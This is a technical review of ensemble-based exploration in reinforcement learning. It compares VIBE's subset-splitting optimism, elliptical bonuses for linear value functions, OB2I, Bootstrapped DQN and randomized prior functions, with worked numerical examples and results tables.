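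Part of this excess came from the 1/13. Feige conjectured that the true constant was 1/e (about 0.37), and Cassel and Rosenberg note that this would cut the factor 26 to 5.5 and allow α = 1/10. Egozcue (2025), in *A short proof of Feige's conjecture for identically distributed random variables*, had already proved the case VIBE needs, in which all samples in a subset have the same distribution. In July 2026, a month after *Quantile of Means*, Fu, Han and colleagues (2026) proved the general conjecture in *Sharp small-deviation inequalities for sums of independent nonnegative random variables*. ChatGPT 5.6 Pro found the initial proof, and the proof checker Lean has verified the result. Nie and Wei (2026) published a separate short proof the same month in *On Feige's conjecture*. The constant cannot be higher than 1/e. A loss that equals m + 1 with probability 1/(m + 1) and is otherwise 0 has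 mean 1, and a subset of m such losses is optimistic only if all of them are 0, which has probability close to 1/e for large m.

The new constant reduces the example's 438 subsets to 93, which is still many more than the ten or so heads that agents use in practice. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) keeps ten tables of Q-values, trains each on a random half of the transitions, and gives them all the same target. The table below compares three numbers of disjoint subsets. The last column gives how far the chosen estimate typically lies below the true mean, in units of σ/√n, if the subsets are large enough for their means to be roughly normal.

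| Subsets | Estimate used | Visits before it can rise above 0 | Distance below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 438 | 7th lowest | 432 | 45 |
| 93 | 10th lowest | 84 | 12 |
| 10 | lowest | 10 | 4.9 |

A confidence bound built directly from the normal distribution would need a distance of about 5.3 to give the same overall guarantee. Even after the improvement, VIBE's implied bonus is more than twice that. Ten heads come close to 5.3 on average but are less reliable. With the constant 1/e, the guaranteed chance that at least one of ten subsets is optimistic is 99 percent. That would be enough for a single check, but the proof requires optimism in every state, at every step and in every episode, which means 100,000 checks in the example.

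The theorem proves that disagreement between heads with separate data can replace a bonus, provided that there are enough heads and far more data than heads, but it does not explain why ten heads work in deep reinforcement learning. The number of heads needed grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The paper includes no experiments, so it is unknown how VIBE performs with fewer subsets than the theorem requires.

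### Is the method count-free?

Cassel and Rosenberg describe VIBE as count-free, and it is in the sense that no formula converts n(s,a) into a bonus and the same code works for losses of any scale. They also extend the theorem to unbounded losses with finite variance, though the constants are larger.

VIBE still relies on visit counts. To send each transition to the smallest subset, the agent must know the sizes of all B subsets for that state and action, and these sizes add up to the visit count. The divisor m + 1 is also a count. An agent that never sees the same state twice cannot use visit counts, so it cannot follow either rule. Assigning transitions to heads at random would remove the need for balancing. The optimism argument would still hold, because Feige's inequality applies to a subset of any size, but the bias bound would need to change, because it assumes that every subset holds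 its fair share of the data.

Dividing by m + 1 is the same as adding one artificial loss of 0 to each subset. This acts as an optimistic prior, like the artificial rewards that make the bootstrap work in bandits, and it keeps the estimate optimistic even when the subsets agree. If an action's loss is always 1, subsets of equal size have zero spread, but the estimate is still too low by 1/(m + 1). With ten subsets, that gap is 0.09 after 100 visits and 0.001 after 10,000. This part of the optimism does track the visit count, but it falls like B/n instead of 1/√n.

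A bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/n fails the rate test but can still support efficient exploration. *Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Optimism* (Lee and Oh, 2025) uses an explicit bonus proportional to 1/n and obtains what was then the sharpest known regret bound for tabular problems. The bonus can shrink this fast because the proof lets the estimates fall slightly short of full optimism.

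When the subsets are large, VIBE's total optimism is roughly 2.2σ√(B/n) + μB/n, where the first term comes from disagreement and the second from the prior. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, also has one term that scales with the noise and another that falls as 1/n. This explains how VIBE can match bonuses designed around the variance, although the disagreement alone still fails the scale test.

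The artificial loss could be smaller without weakening the guarantee. Weisstein's MathWorld entry *Feige's Conjecture* reports a later proof that adding any amount c to the divisor gives a probability of at least c/(1 + c) or 1/e, whichever is smaller. A c of about 0.58 is therefore enough for 1/e, and it would cut the prior's contribution by about 40 percent.

### From bandits to tables

The idea of splitting data to create optimism came from bandits. In *Batch Ensemble for Variance Dependent Regret in Stochastic Bandits*, Cassel, Levy and Mansour (2024) divide each arm's losses among batches, compute each batch's mean with two added to the divisor, and choose the arm with the lowest batch mean. For losses of 0 or 1, each batch is optimistic with probability at least 1/4, so (7/2) ln(2T/δ) batches are enough for T rounds. For T = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, that is 40 batches.

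With the minimum, regret grows with the square of the logarithm of T, because all the batch means must be close to the truth for their minimum to be close, and a batch can stray further when there are more of them. A quantile is less affected by a few stray batches, and in the bandit case it removes one of the two logarithms. Without warm-up samples, the earlier proof also covered only losses that are 0 or 1, or symmetric around their mean. The extension to all bounded losses was a conjecture. Feige's inequality made that conjecture unnecessary, because it covers any nonnegative loss once the divisor includes the added 1.

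Cassel and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds in each of five settings. When losses were 0 or 1, their method came close to KL-UCB, a strong algorithm designed for rewards of that kind. It beat KL-UCB on normally and exponentially distributed losses. This is good evidence that the method adapts to noise it has no information about, although only for problems without states.

Viel, Viano and Cevher (2025), in *IL-SOAR*, applied the batch ensemble to small tables of states, for an agent that imitates an expert's demonstrations. Their algorithm uses explicit visit counts to distribute transitions among 36 ln(SAK/δ) heads, which is about 465 for the example above. Because the bandit proof handles only two outcomes, they replace every transition with a tree of two-way choices. This raises the number of states from S to as many as S². The number of episodes their bound requires grows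 like S⁴, while the leading term of VIBE's bound grows like S. With ten states, that is a factor of 1,000. VIBE avoids the trees by using Feige's inequality, which allows L + V\*(s′) to take any number of values.

*IL-SOAR* also links the minimum directly to the spread. It proves the same guarantee for an agent that subtracts √B times the spread from the mean, because no member of a group of B numbers can lie further than that below the group's mean. The neural version uses four heads, for which the proof's formula would subtract twice the spread, but it subtracts the spread only once and caps it at a threshold. On four simulated robots, the modified agents needed about half as many episodes to reach the same performance. The best threshold ranged from 0.1 to 100 across tasks and algorithms, so the size of the spread had no consistent meaning across tasks. These results support the spread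 as a practical aid to exploration, but they don't test the theory, which would require hundreds of heads.

### Guarantees that rely on added noise

Earlier guarantees for randomized value estimates took a different route. In randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), the agent adds random noise to its estimates before each episode, finds the policy that is best according to the noisy estimates, and follows it until the episode ends. In a table, the noise for each step, state and action is normal with variance

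β / (n + 1)

where β is a constant that the designer sets. The agent doesn't need the count to produce this noise. It can instead add independent normal noise with variance β to every stored reward, include one purely random artificial value, and average. The average of n + 1 such noise terms has exactly the variance in the formula.

If several heads each do this with their own noise and share the same next-state value, the standard deviation of their estimates is √β/√(n + 1), regardless of the rewards. This spread passes the ranking, rate and scale tests by construction, apart from sampling error, but β must be large enough to cover the worst case.

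*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband et al., 2017) gives a guarantee for RLSVI that holds on average over problems drawn from a particular prior, but hard problems may be rare under that prior. Russo's *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) proves a regret bound for every problem, proportional to H³S^(3/2)√(AK) apart from logarithms. The proof shows that each noisy value function has a significant chance of being optimistic, the same kind of property that VIBE gets from Feige's inequality. RLSVI draws only one value function per episode, so it relies on drawing an optimistic one often enough, whereas VIBE makes all its estimates optimistic at once.

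In the ten-state example, Russo's bound is larger than VIBE's leading term by a factor of H^(3/2)·S, about 316, before constants and logarithms. He conjectured that a factor of S in his bound was an artefact of the proof. Later papers, including *Improved Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (2020) and *Near-Optimal Randomized Exploration for Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2021), tightened the analysis. The noise that the 2019 proof requires is as conservative as VIBE's subsets. With β = ½SH³ ln(2HSAK), the noise's standard deviation stays above 10, the largest possible total loss, until about 645 visits.

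Bayes-UCBVI, the algorithm in *From Dirichlet to Rubin* (2022), is closer to VIBE. It has no bonus either, and it acts on a quantile of a posterior distribution over Q-values. Its regret also matches the best possible rate. Cassel and Rosenberg object that the posterior is built from transition counts and that the method assumes known rewards. VIBE needs neither a posterior nor known rewards, but it does keep the subset sizes.

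### Beyond tables

It is an open question, as Cassel and Rosenberg note, whether VIBE's guarantee extends to linear or neural value functions. Viel and colleagues leave the linear case to future work. *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (2026) proves a regret bound for an ensemble in bandits with linear rewards, but bandits have no next-state values to estimate.

Several parts of the proof depend on the table. A network has no separate entry for each state and action, so there is nothing to balance and no obvious place for the added one. The proof also applies the single-action result to every state, which is impossible with infinitely many states. Each estimate in a table uses only samples of its own state and action, and subset 3 of one action has no connection with subset 3 of another. A neural head would fit its share of all the data with one set of weights, so an error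 in one state would affect its values in others.

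## Linear value functions: when the spread equals a confidence bonus

In a table, a visit to one state and action reveals nothing about the value of another. The simplest way to share information is a linear value function. A list of d numbers, the feature vector φ(s,a), describes each state and action, and the value is a weighted sum of them:

Q(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀw

The agent learns the d weights in w. Uncertainty about a linear value function has an exact formula, the elliptical bonus. An ensemble trained in the usual way does not reproduce this bonus, but one whose heads train in a particular way can.

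### Counting in feature space

The agent fits w by least squares. It looks for weights whose predictions are close to the TD targets y and adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to keep the weights small. The solution is

w = Λ⁻¹ Σ φᵢyᵢ, with Λ = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

where the sums run over the transitions in the data. The matrix Λ records how much data the agent has in each direction of feature space, and the elliptical bonus is

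√( φᵀΛ⁻¹φ )

LSVI-UCB (Jin et al., 2020) adds a multiple of this bonus to every Q-value and has a proven regret bound. *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction* (Bai et al., 2021) describes (φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)⁻¹ as a pseudo-count, because the bonus is one over its square root.

In the tabular case, each state-action pair has its own feature, so φ is 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere. Each visit to a pair adds 1 to its diagonal entry of Λ, which equals n + λ after n visits. The pseudo-count is therefore the ordinary count plus λ, and with λ = 1 the bonus is 1/√(n+1).

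When features overlap, the pseudo-count and the visit count can differ greatly. Suppose there are two features, and the agent has tried the action (1,0) 100 times and the action (0,1) 100 times. With λ = 1, both diagonal entries of Λ are 101 and the others are 0. The agent has never tried the action φ = (1,1)/√2, but

φᵀΛ⁻¹φ = ½ · 1/101 + ½ · 1/101 = 1/101

so its bonus is about 0.1, the same as for the two familiar actions. This makes sense because the value of the new action is (w₁ + w₂)/√2, and the agent has measured both weights. A bonus of 1/√(n+1) based on its own visits would be 1.

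The bonus can also stay large despite plentiful data if all the data lie in one direction. If every sample has the feature vector (1,1)/√2, the agent can estimate the sum of the two weights but not each weight separately. After 100 such samples, the bonus for (1,0) is 0.71, which corresponds to a pseudo-count of about 2, and the pseudo-count is still about 2 after a million.

If φ has length 1, an action with n visits has a bonus of at most 1/√(n+λ), and data on other actions can only lower it. An action with more visits can still have a larger bonus than one with fewer. For example, an action whose only feature is a third one that no other action uses has a bonus of 0.5 after three visits, while the untried action (1,1)/√2 has a bonus of 0.1.

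The difference matters most where states rarely repeat. The squared bonuses, summed over the transitions in the data, add up to at most d, the number of features. With 100 features and a million transitions, the root-mean-square bonus is at most 0.01, even if the agent has visited each state-action pair in the data only once.

### When counts are the wrong yardstick

Osband and colleagues' paper on randomized prior functions illustrates this problem with a linear bandit, where the agent picks a vector x and receives xᵀθ plus noise. They compared the uncertainty about xᵀθ with a bonus from a density model, which estimates how often the agent has chosen vectors near x. The two did not match. The paper shows this only in a figure, but a one-dimensional example explains it. After 100 tries at x = 1, with λ = 1, the uncertainty at x is |x|/√101. That is about 0.1 at x = 1, about 0.05 at x = 0.5,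 and zero at x = 0, where the expected reward is 0 whatever θ is. A density model gives its largest bonuses far from x = 1, including at x = 0, where the agent has nothing to learn.

The number of measurements this mistake wastes grows quickly with the number of dimensions, d. Osband and colleagues point out that an agent with a count-based bonus needs on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ measurements to cover the space to within a distance ε, while an agent that exploits linearity needs a number roughly proportional to d. For ε = 0.1 and d = 10, the count-based agent needs about ten billion measurements, while the other needs some multiple of ten.

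The saving depends on the values being linear in the features. If the two features in the earlier example interact, the value of (1,1)/√2 could be far from (w₁ + w₂)/√2. The bonus would still be 0.1, and more tries of (1,0) and (0,1) would shrink it without correcting the error. Linear heads would agree on the wrong value, much as Khan and Šiljak's predictors agreed when the floor became slippery. A raw count is the better guide here because it still marks the action as untried.

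### A theorem about ensembles that contains no ensemble

Bai and colleagues' algorithm, OB2I, replaces the elliptical bonus with the spread of several Q-value heads. Their theorem states that the two are equivalent when values are linear. The formal version concerns the weights for a single step of an episode and makes four assumptions:

- Before any data arrive, w has a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance I/λ.
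- Each target y equals φᵀw plus normal noise with variance 1.
- The observations are independent.
- The value function for the next step is fixed, so each y is a known number.

The proof applies Bayes' rule. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior density of w is the log prior plus the log likelihood:

−½ λ‖w‖² − ½ Σ (yᵢ − φᵢᵀw)²

The terms that are quadratic in w add up to −½ wᵀΛw. Completing the square turns the whole expression into

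−½ (w − μ)ᵀΛ(w − μ), with μ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φᵢyᵢ

which is the log density of a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Λ⁻¹. The variance of Q = φᵀw is therefore φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, the square of the elliptical bonus. (The published proof omits a λ and prints Λ⁻¹ for Λ in one line, but its conclusion is correct.)

The targets affect the mean but not the variance, so this measure of uncertainty depends only on which actions the agent has tried. If we assume the noise has standard deviation σ, the uncertainty is σ times an elliptical bonus with λσ² in place of λ. In value learning, the noise includes the randomness of the next state, and the amount of randomness usually differs from state to state, so no single σ is right everywhere. Fixing the next-step values limits the variance to one step of uncertainty, as with VIBE's shared targets.

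The proof computes the variance of a Bayesian posterior, whereas OB2I measures the spread of ten trained networks. Bai and colleagues connect the two by remarking that the bootstrap distribution matches the posterior when the prior is uninformative, and approaches it as the amount of data grows.

The remark is roughly right for heads that resample their data. Suppose linear heads train on Bernoulli masks with subset fraction p, the noise has the same σ everywhere, and every direction has plenty of data. The calculation for a single action carries over, and the spread is about

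σ √((1−p)/p) · √( φᵀG⁻¹φ ), with G = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

At p = 0.5, this spread is σ times the elliptical bonus with λ set to 0. But λ determines the bonus in directions without data, where exploration matters most. With a small weight penalty, every resampled head assigns a value of 0 to such a direction, so the spread is 0, while the elliptical bonus is at its maximum of 1/√λ.

OB2I trains all ten heads on the same transitions (p = 1), without resampling, so they differ only in their random starting weights and their separate target networks. If linear heads were trained this way, by gradient descent to convergence and without a penalty, the updates would change the weights only in directions that appear in the data. The heads would reach the same answer in those directions and keep their random starting weights in the rest. In the example with two features, one try each of (1,0) and (0,1) would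 reduce the spread for every action to zero, and the other 198 tries would make no difference. The spread would depend on whether the agent had seen a direction, but not on how often.

Separate target networks can add disagreement except at the last step of an episode, where there is no next state. Neural heads keep more of their diversity than linear heads, which Bai and colleagues attribute to random starting weights and non-convex training. They fitted 20 networks to the same 60 data points, and the networks agreed where the points were dense and diverged elsewhere. The networks therefore pass the ranking test, but only in one plot, which doesn't test how quickly disagreement shrinks as data accumulate.

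### Training heads that sample the posterior

Osband and colleagues prove a lemma that closes the gap for linear models. Each head k draws random weights w̃ₖ from the prior and adds its own normal noise zₖᵢ, with variance 1, to every target. It then minimises

Σ (yᵢ + zₖᵢ − φᵢᵀw)² + λ‖w − w̃ₖ‖²

which pulls the head towards its own random draw instead of towards zero. The solution is

wₖ = μ + Λ⁻¹ ( Σ φᵢzₖᵢ + λw̃ₖ )

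The two terms in the bracket are independent. The first has covariance Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ and the second has covariance λ² · I/λ = λI, so their sum has covariance Λ. The covariance of wₖ is therefore Λ⁻¹ΛΛ⁻¹ = Λ⁻¹, which is the posterior covariance. With many heads, the spread equals the elliptical bonus for every state and action. With ten heads, it has a sampling error of about 24 percent.

Both sources of randomness are necessary. The table shows the spread for a single action with its own feature and λ = 1:

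| Visits n | Noisy targets only | Random prior draw only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.19 | 0.038 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 |

Without the prior draw, the heads agree exactly about an action that the agent has never tried. Without the noise, the spread falls like 1/n, as it did with a fixed amount of artificial data in the bandit examples. With both, the spread is exactly 1/√(n+1). As in RLSVI, the added noise makes the spread independent of the rewards, but the designer has to choose how much noise to add. If the true noise has standard deviation 0.2 and the designer adds noise with standard deviation 1, the spread is about five times too large once data are plentiful.

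In the lemma's second form, a head is the sum of a fixed random function φᵀw̃ₖ and a trained part that the penalty pulls towards zero. This gives the same distribution. Osband and colleagues carry this form over to deep networks as randomized prior functions, replacing the Gaussian noise with bootstrap masks so that the spread can adapt to noise that varies between states.

In *Ensemble Sampling*, Lu and Van Roy (2017) prove the same result under the explicit condition that the sequence of actions is fixed in advance. An agent that chooses actions using its own heads breaks this condition. When noise makes an action look too good in one head, the agent tries it and the new data correct the head, but when noise makes an action look too bad in every head, the agent avoids it and the error remains. The heads are then no longer independent draws from the posterior, and this dependence delayed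 a correct theory of linear ensembles for years.

### The extension to wide networks

Bai and colleagues extend their theorem to very wide two-layer neural networks. Training such a network barely changes its weights, so its output is approximately linear in them, with features fixed by the random starting weights. The proof for linear values then applies to those features.

This requires that the network learn no new features and that it train like a Bayesian linear regression, with the noise and prior draw that the lemma needs. OB2I meets neither requirement. Bai and colleagues themselves say that LSVI-UCB is impractical for deep networks, partly because Λ has to be recomputed from all past data whenever φ changes. Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, also see wide networks as a way to extend linear theory to neural heads, but leave the proof to future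 work.

### OB2I in a maze and on Atari games

OB2I adds the spread to the reward and to the value of the next state. It also replays whole episodes backwards, so that uncertainty about late states reaches early ones in a single pass. Bai and colleagues compared it with three other agents built on ten heads, and gave all of them the same backward updates.

Their first test was a 10 × 10 maze with walls on 30, 40 or 50 percent of the cells. The agent sees its row and column as two handwritten digits, and the environment draws new images of those digits at every step. The maze has only 100 cells, but the same pair of images almost never recurs, so exact counts of observations would be useless. The agent slips on 10 percent of its moves, loses 1 point for hitting a wall and gains 1,000 for reaching the goal. Bai and colleagues trained 50 agents on 50 random mazes at each wall density, for 200,000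 steps each. OB2I took the shortest routes relative to the best possible path, but the results appear only as curves.

They also mapped the bonus along a trained agent's route and found it high at bottlenecks, the cells that every route to the goal must cross. They took this as a sign that the bonus guides the agent through critical places. But it also suggests that the bonus tracks visit counts poorly, because a trained agent crosses those cells in every successful episode, so a count-based bonus would be low there.

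Each agent trained on 49 Atari games for 20 million frames with five random seeds. Scores are normalised so that random play is 0 and human play is 100 percent.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Games in which OB2I beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OB2I | 765% | 50% | |
| Spread used only to choose actions | 610% | 38% | 34 |
| Information-directed sampling | 622% | 44% | 35 |
| Random head for each episode, no bonus | 553% | 36% | 36 |

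The means exaggerate the difference. Based on the raw scores, two games, Krull and Video Pinball, account for about 181 of the 212 points between OB2I and the agent without a bonus. The median and the number of games won are better evidence, and they show a moderate gain. OB2I scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and random network distillation (RND), a novelty bonus based on prediction error, has reached 8,152 points.

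Bai and colleagues also tested OB2I with parts removed on three games. In Freeway, the full agent scored 32.1, compared with 21.5 without the bonus, 20.5 without the backward updates and 18.3 without either. Replacing the spread with RND's bonus gave 22.6. The other two games showed the same pattern. However, they had tuned OB2I's bonus weight on five games that included all three, so this comparison favours OB2I.

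The strongest evidence against reading OB2I's spread as a count is how it changes during training. The average bonus was low at the start, rose quickly once the agent began to explore, and then declined. A count-based bonus is highest at the start, when every count is zero. Bai and colleagues attribute the low start to a lack of diversity among the randomly initialised heads, and they make the agent take some random actions early on to compensate. The later decline is consistent with a count-based bonus, so the spread may carry some information about visits once training is under way.

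### How many heads a linear model needs

The lemma gives the distribution of each head but not the number of heads an agent needs. The differences between K weight vectors span at most K − 1 dimensions. In a model with 100 features, ten heads therefore have zero spread along at least 91 independent directions, even without data there. Most actions' feature vectors do not lie exactly in such a direction, so their spread is nonzero but noisy.

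In the worst case, an ensemble with too few heads has regret that grows linearly. Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, consider an agent that picks a random head each round and may choose any action vector of length at most 1. If it has d/2 heads or fewer, there is a problem in which, with probability at least one half, its regret after n rounds is at least n/4 for every n. The action with the highest estimated value under each head points along that head's weight vector, and data from such actions change the weights only within the space that the heads' random starting weights span. The agent therefore never tries an action outside that space, which covers at most half of the d dimensions.

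It took longer to prove that a moderate number of heads is enough. Lu and Van Roy stated in 2017 that the number needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, multiplied by a factor for the number of actions. Qin and colleagues found the error in the proof, which compares the ensemble with a Thompson sampling agent that chooses its actions from the ensemble's data, then treats that agent's regret as if the agent had gathered its own data. The bound from Qin and colleagues was the first correct one, but to match Thompson sampling it needs about as many heads as the number of actions times the number of rounds, divided by the number of features, d. With 100 actions, 10,000 rounds and ten features, that is 100,000 heads.

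*Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári, 2023) reduced the number of heads required to the order of d log T for T rounds, regardless of the number of actions. Its regret bound grows as d^(5/2)√T, ignoring logarithms. The 2026 paper improves this to d^(3/2)√T, the rate for Thompson sampling, with the same order of heads. The number of heads grows with d for a reason similar to VIBE's. In every direction and every round, at least a tenth of the heads must have enough noise to make them optimistic. The chance of failure in any one direction falls exponentially with the number of heads, and the number of directions to check grows exponentially with d.

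*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* lowers the required ensemble size to the order of d log d + d log log T. Its agent draws fresh noise for all the heads whenever the data in some direction have more than doubled, so each set of noise has to work only for a limited time. The agent can do this without revisiting old data because Λ summarises everything it needs, but a neural ensemble has no such summary.

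The constants are far too large for direct use. The theorem in the 2026 paper by Janz and colleagues requires 2,000·d·ln(n/δ) heads. With ten features, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, that is about 244,000, far more than the number of rounds. It also multiplies the heads' noise by a factor of more than 350, so their spread has the shape of the elliptical bonus but not its size. The 2023 paper acknowledges that ensembles have no clear advantage in the linear case over Thompson sampling, which can draw from the exact posterior with little computation. The theory is mainly useful for checking whether the method is sound before people apply it to networks.

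Lu and Van Roy's experiments suggest that far fewer heads can work. In one, the reward came from a single artificial neuron with 100 inputs, and the agent chose among 100 fixed actions. Ten heads outperformed the best-tuned ε-greedy agent, and 50 heads had regret orders of magnitude lower than that agent's. Both ensembles had fewer heads than inputs. The lower bound doesn't rule this out, because it concerns an agent that can choose any direction and so never leaves the space its heads span. With a fixed list of actions, each choice can bring in data from outside that space.

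## Bootstrapped DQN and how much data the heads should share

Bootstrapped DQN (Osband et al., 2016) does not need the matrix Λ that makes the elliptical bonus impractical for deep networks. It gives a deep Q-network several heads and explores by following one of them at a time. Despite its name, the agent that played the Atari games did not resample the data for each head. Many later neural ensembles borrow its design, including this choice.

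### The algorithm step by step

The Atari agent learns from screen images. Three convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns, form the shared trunk. Ten heads branch off it, each with a layer of 512 units and one output per action. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. At the start of an episode, it picks one head at random and takes the action that this head values most until the episode ends.
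2. It stores every transition with a Bernoulli(p) mask of ten flags, one per head. The agent draws the flags once per episode, so a head gets either all of an episode or none of it.
3. Every four steps, it draws 32 transitions from the last million. Each head computes a target from its own target network and moves towards it if its flag is 1.
4. The trunk receives the gradients from all ten heads, divided by ten.
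5. Every 10,000 steps, the agent copies the current weights into the target networks.

The agent stores the flags, so a head that skips a transition once skips it every time the replay buffer returns it. Each head learns from its own fixed subset of the data, as in the statistical bootstrap. The targets follow the Double DQN rule, in which the current weights choose the next action and an older copy of the weights supplies its value. This reduces the overestimation caused by taking a maximum over noisy estimates. The agent takes less than 20 percent longer to run than an ordinary DQN.

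### Chains and Atari games

Osband and colleagues first tested the idea on a chain of N states. The agent starts near the left end, where a small reward is easy to find, and the large reward is at the far right. An agent that explores by taking occasional random actions rarely gets there. The paper gives 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes as a lower bound on the expected learning time of any such strategy. For a chain of 30 states, that is about 524,000 episodes, while each agent in the experiment had 2,000.

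Only Bootstrapped DQN performed well on long chains. Two other methods trained the same kind of heads but failed, one switching to a new head at every step and the other following the majority vote. Besides a useful spread among its heads, the agent therefore needed to follow one head long enough to reach the distant reward. In a noisy variant, where moving right succeeds only half the time, Bootstrapped DQN did about as well as an efficient Bayesian algorithm that was given the exact table of states.

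On 49 Atari games, Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30 percent faster than DQN on average, but its best scores were not higher overall. They beat Double DQN's in 24 games, fell short in 24 and tied in Pong. On a normalised measure of cumulative reward over the first 20 million frames of 14 games, Bootstrapped DQN scored 0.41 and Double DQN scored 0.35. Leaving out the division by ten in step 4 raised Bootstrapped DQN's score to 0.62, although that version sometimes stopped improving early. In Montezuma's Revenge, Bootstrapped DQN found the first key after 20 million frames but did not learn properly from the experience. DQN never found the key in 200 million frames.

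### The sweep over p

Osband and colleagues then varied the subset fraction p. The agent scored about the same at every value they tried, and always better than DQN. Smaller values require more computation. At p = 0.5, a head uses only about 16 of the 32 transitions in a batch, so it needs twice as many batches for the same amount of training. They therefore chose p = 1, which means no resampling.

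For a single action with noisy rewards, moving from p = 0.5 to p = 1 reduces the spread from σ/√n to zero. The Atari scores did not register any such change. Osband and colleagues call this strange and offer four possible reasons:

- Each head has its own target network, so the same transition can push two heads in different directions.
- Atari games are deterministic, so a single observation of a transition is already correct.
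- The heads start from different random weights and may generalise differently even where they agree on the data.
- DQN learns slowly and sees many near-identical transitions, so heads with p = 0.5 would probably see much the same data anyway.

The second reason matches the formula for a single action, which gives no spread without noise. The fourth can be checked with arithmetic. If the buffer holds copies of a transition from ten different episodes, a head with p = 0.5 misses all of them only about one time in a thousand. The paper contains no experiment that separates the four reasons, and it calls for more research on when data sharing matters.

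In their own regression test, however, resampling was essential for meaningful uncertainty estimates. They trained 50 small networks on resampled versions of 20 noisy data points. That task had noise, very little data and no target networks, so three of the four reasons did not apply.

The sweep is good evidence that an agent can explore deterministic games without resampling if its heads have their own targets. It provides little evidence about whether the spread is a sound measure of uncertainty, because it compared only scores. Bootstrapped DQN never uses the size of the spread and needs only an occasional head that prefers an untried action, so a spread that was five times too large or fell at the wrong rate might produce a similar score. Judging the spread itself would have required the rate test or the scale test.

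In the 2016 paper's sweep, Bootstrapped DQN performed similarly with and without resampling, and the paper gives saving computation as the reason for p = 1. Later work sometimes overstates this result, as when Chen and colleagues wrote that Bootstrapped DQN performed best without resampling. They also gave all their heads the same data, so their exploration bonus came entirely from random starting weights and separate targets.

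Other designs kept the masks. *SUNRISE* (Lee, Laskin and colleagues, 2020) trained five separate agents with stored masks and separate targets. It used the spread as a bonus for choosing actions and to give less weight to training targets on which the agents disagreed. The weight is a sigmoid of the spread and ranges from 1, for perfect agreement, down to 0.5. The five questions listed for the experiments include the effects of the weighting and of the number of agents, but not the effect of the masks. *SUNRISE* leaves the subset fraction as a setting for the user, and some users turn the masks off, as in *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025).

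### Where the differences between heads come from

Heads can differ because of their starting weights, their data or their targets. These sources respond differently to visits.

Random starting weights make the heads disagree everywhere before training, and training then pulls them together where there are data. Neural heads keep more of their disagreement than linear ones, but no theory relates the remaining disagreement to visit counts. With p = 1, how fast the heads converge depends on the number of gradient updates as well as the number of visits. A pair that the agent visits often takes up more of the replay buffer and gets more updates, so the spread may still fall as visits accumulate. The rate would then depend on the learning rate, the batch size and the network, and there is no reason to expect it to be 1/√n.

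Different data are the only source that produces the 1/√n rate by itself, and only when outcomes are noisy.

Separate targets pass disagreement from one state to another. Suppose two heads value the next state at 0.8 and 1.2. With γ = 0.9 and no reward, the same transition gives them targets of 0.72 and 1.08. Osband and colleagues suggest that small differences between starting weights can grow this way as heads train on different targets. But if the heads agree on every next state, their targets are identical, so disagreement must first come from one of the other two sources.

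A shared trunk weakens the link between disagreement and visit counts. If the trunk gives two screens the same features, each head must give both the same values, so the spread is the same for both even if the agent has seen one a thousand times and the other never. The masks also withhold almost no data from the trunk, since with ten heads and p = 0.5, 99.9 percent of transitions train at least one head.

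In the Atari network, the trunk and one head together have roughly 1.7 million weights, of which the trunk has about 78,000, or less than 5 percent. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) still found that diversity, measured by how evenly the ten heads' votes were spread over the actions, fell as the heads shared more layers. Separate networks were not much slower than a shared trunk. On the hardware used in the paper, 200 million frames took about 3.5 days with ten separate networks, 3 days with a shared trunk and 2 days with a single Double DQN agent.

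As with a single action, a smaller p makes the heads more diverse but less accurate, because each learns from less data. In games with rare rewards, the loss of accuracy can be abrupt. If the agent finds a key for the first time and p = 0.5, only about five of the ten heads can learn from that episode. The others keep their old values, which preserves disagreement about a state the agent has barely visited. But if the agent follows one of those heads in the next episode, its behavior won't reflect the discovery.

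### Where masks helped

Miłoś, Kuciński and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-sensitive Learning and Planning with Ensembles*, found a large benefit from masks. Their agent chooses moves by searching ahead with an exact model of the environment and uses value networks to judge the positions it reaches. They tested it on a simplified Montezuma's Revenge with 24 rooms, where the agent is rewarded only for reaching the treasure room within 300 steps. The agent trained 20 small networks, drew ten of them for each episode, and scored moves by the mean of the ten value estimates plus three times their spread.

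| Agent | Runs that solved the task | Average rooms visited |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0 of 43 | 4.7 |
| 20 networks, no spread bonus | 2 of 40 | 5.8 |
| 20 networks, spread bonus, no masks | 22 of 50 | 13.0 |
| 20 networks, spread bonus and masks | 30 of 37 | 17.5 |

If masks made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the last two rows would arise by chance less than one time in 500. This is better evidence about the spread than the Atari sweep, because the agent almost never succeeds without the spread bonus (second row). A change that improves its success rate has therefore probably made the spread a better guide to exploration.

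Miłoś and colleagues suggest that masks stop the networks from converging too early on the same values. They saw this in Deep Sea, a grid in which only one sequence of moves reaches the reward. Without masks, agents on larger grids often got stuck on a single poor path. With masks, maps showed that the spread was high everywhere at first and lower in states the agent had explored. This pattern passes the ranking test, at least by eye. The value function in that experiment has one weight per state, so it is effectively a table, and updating the estimate for one state does not directly change the estimate for another.

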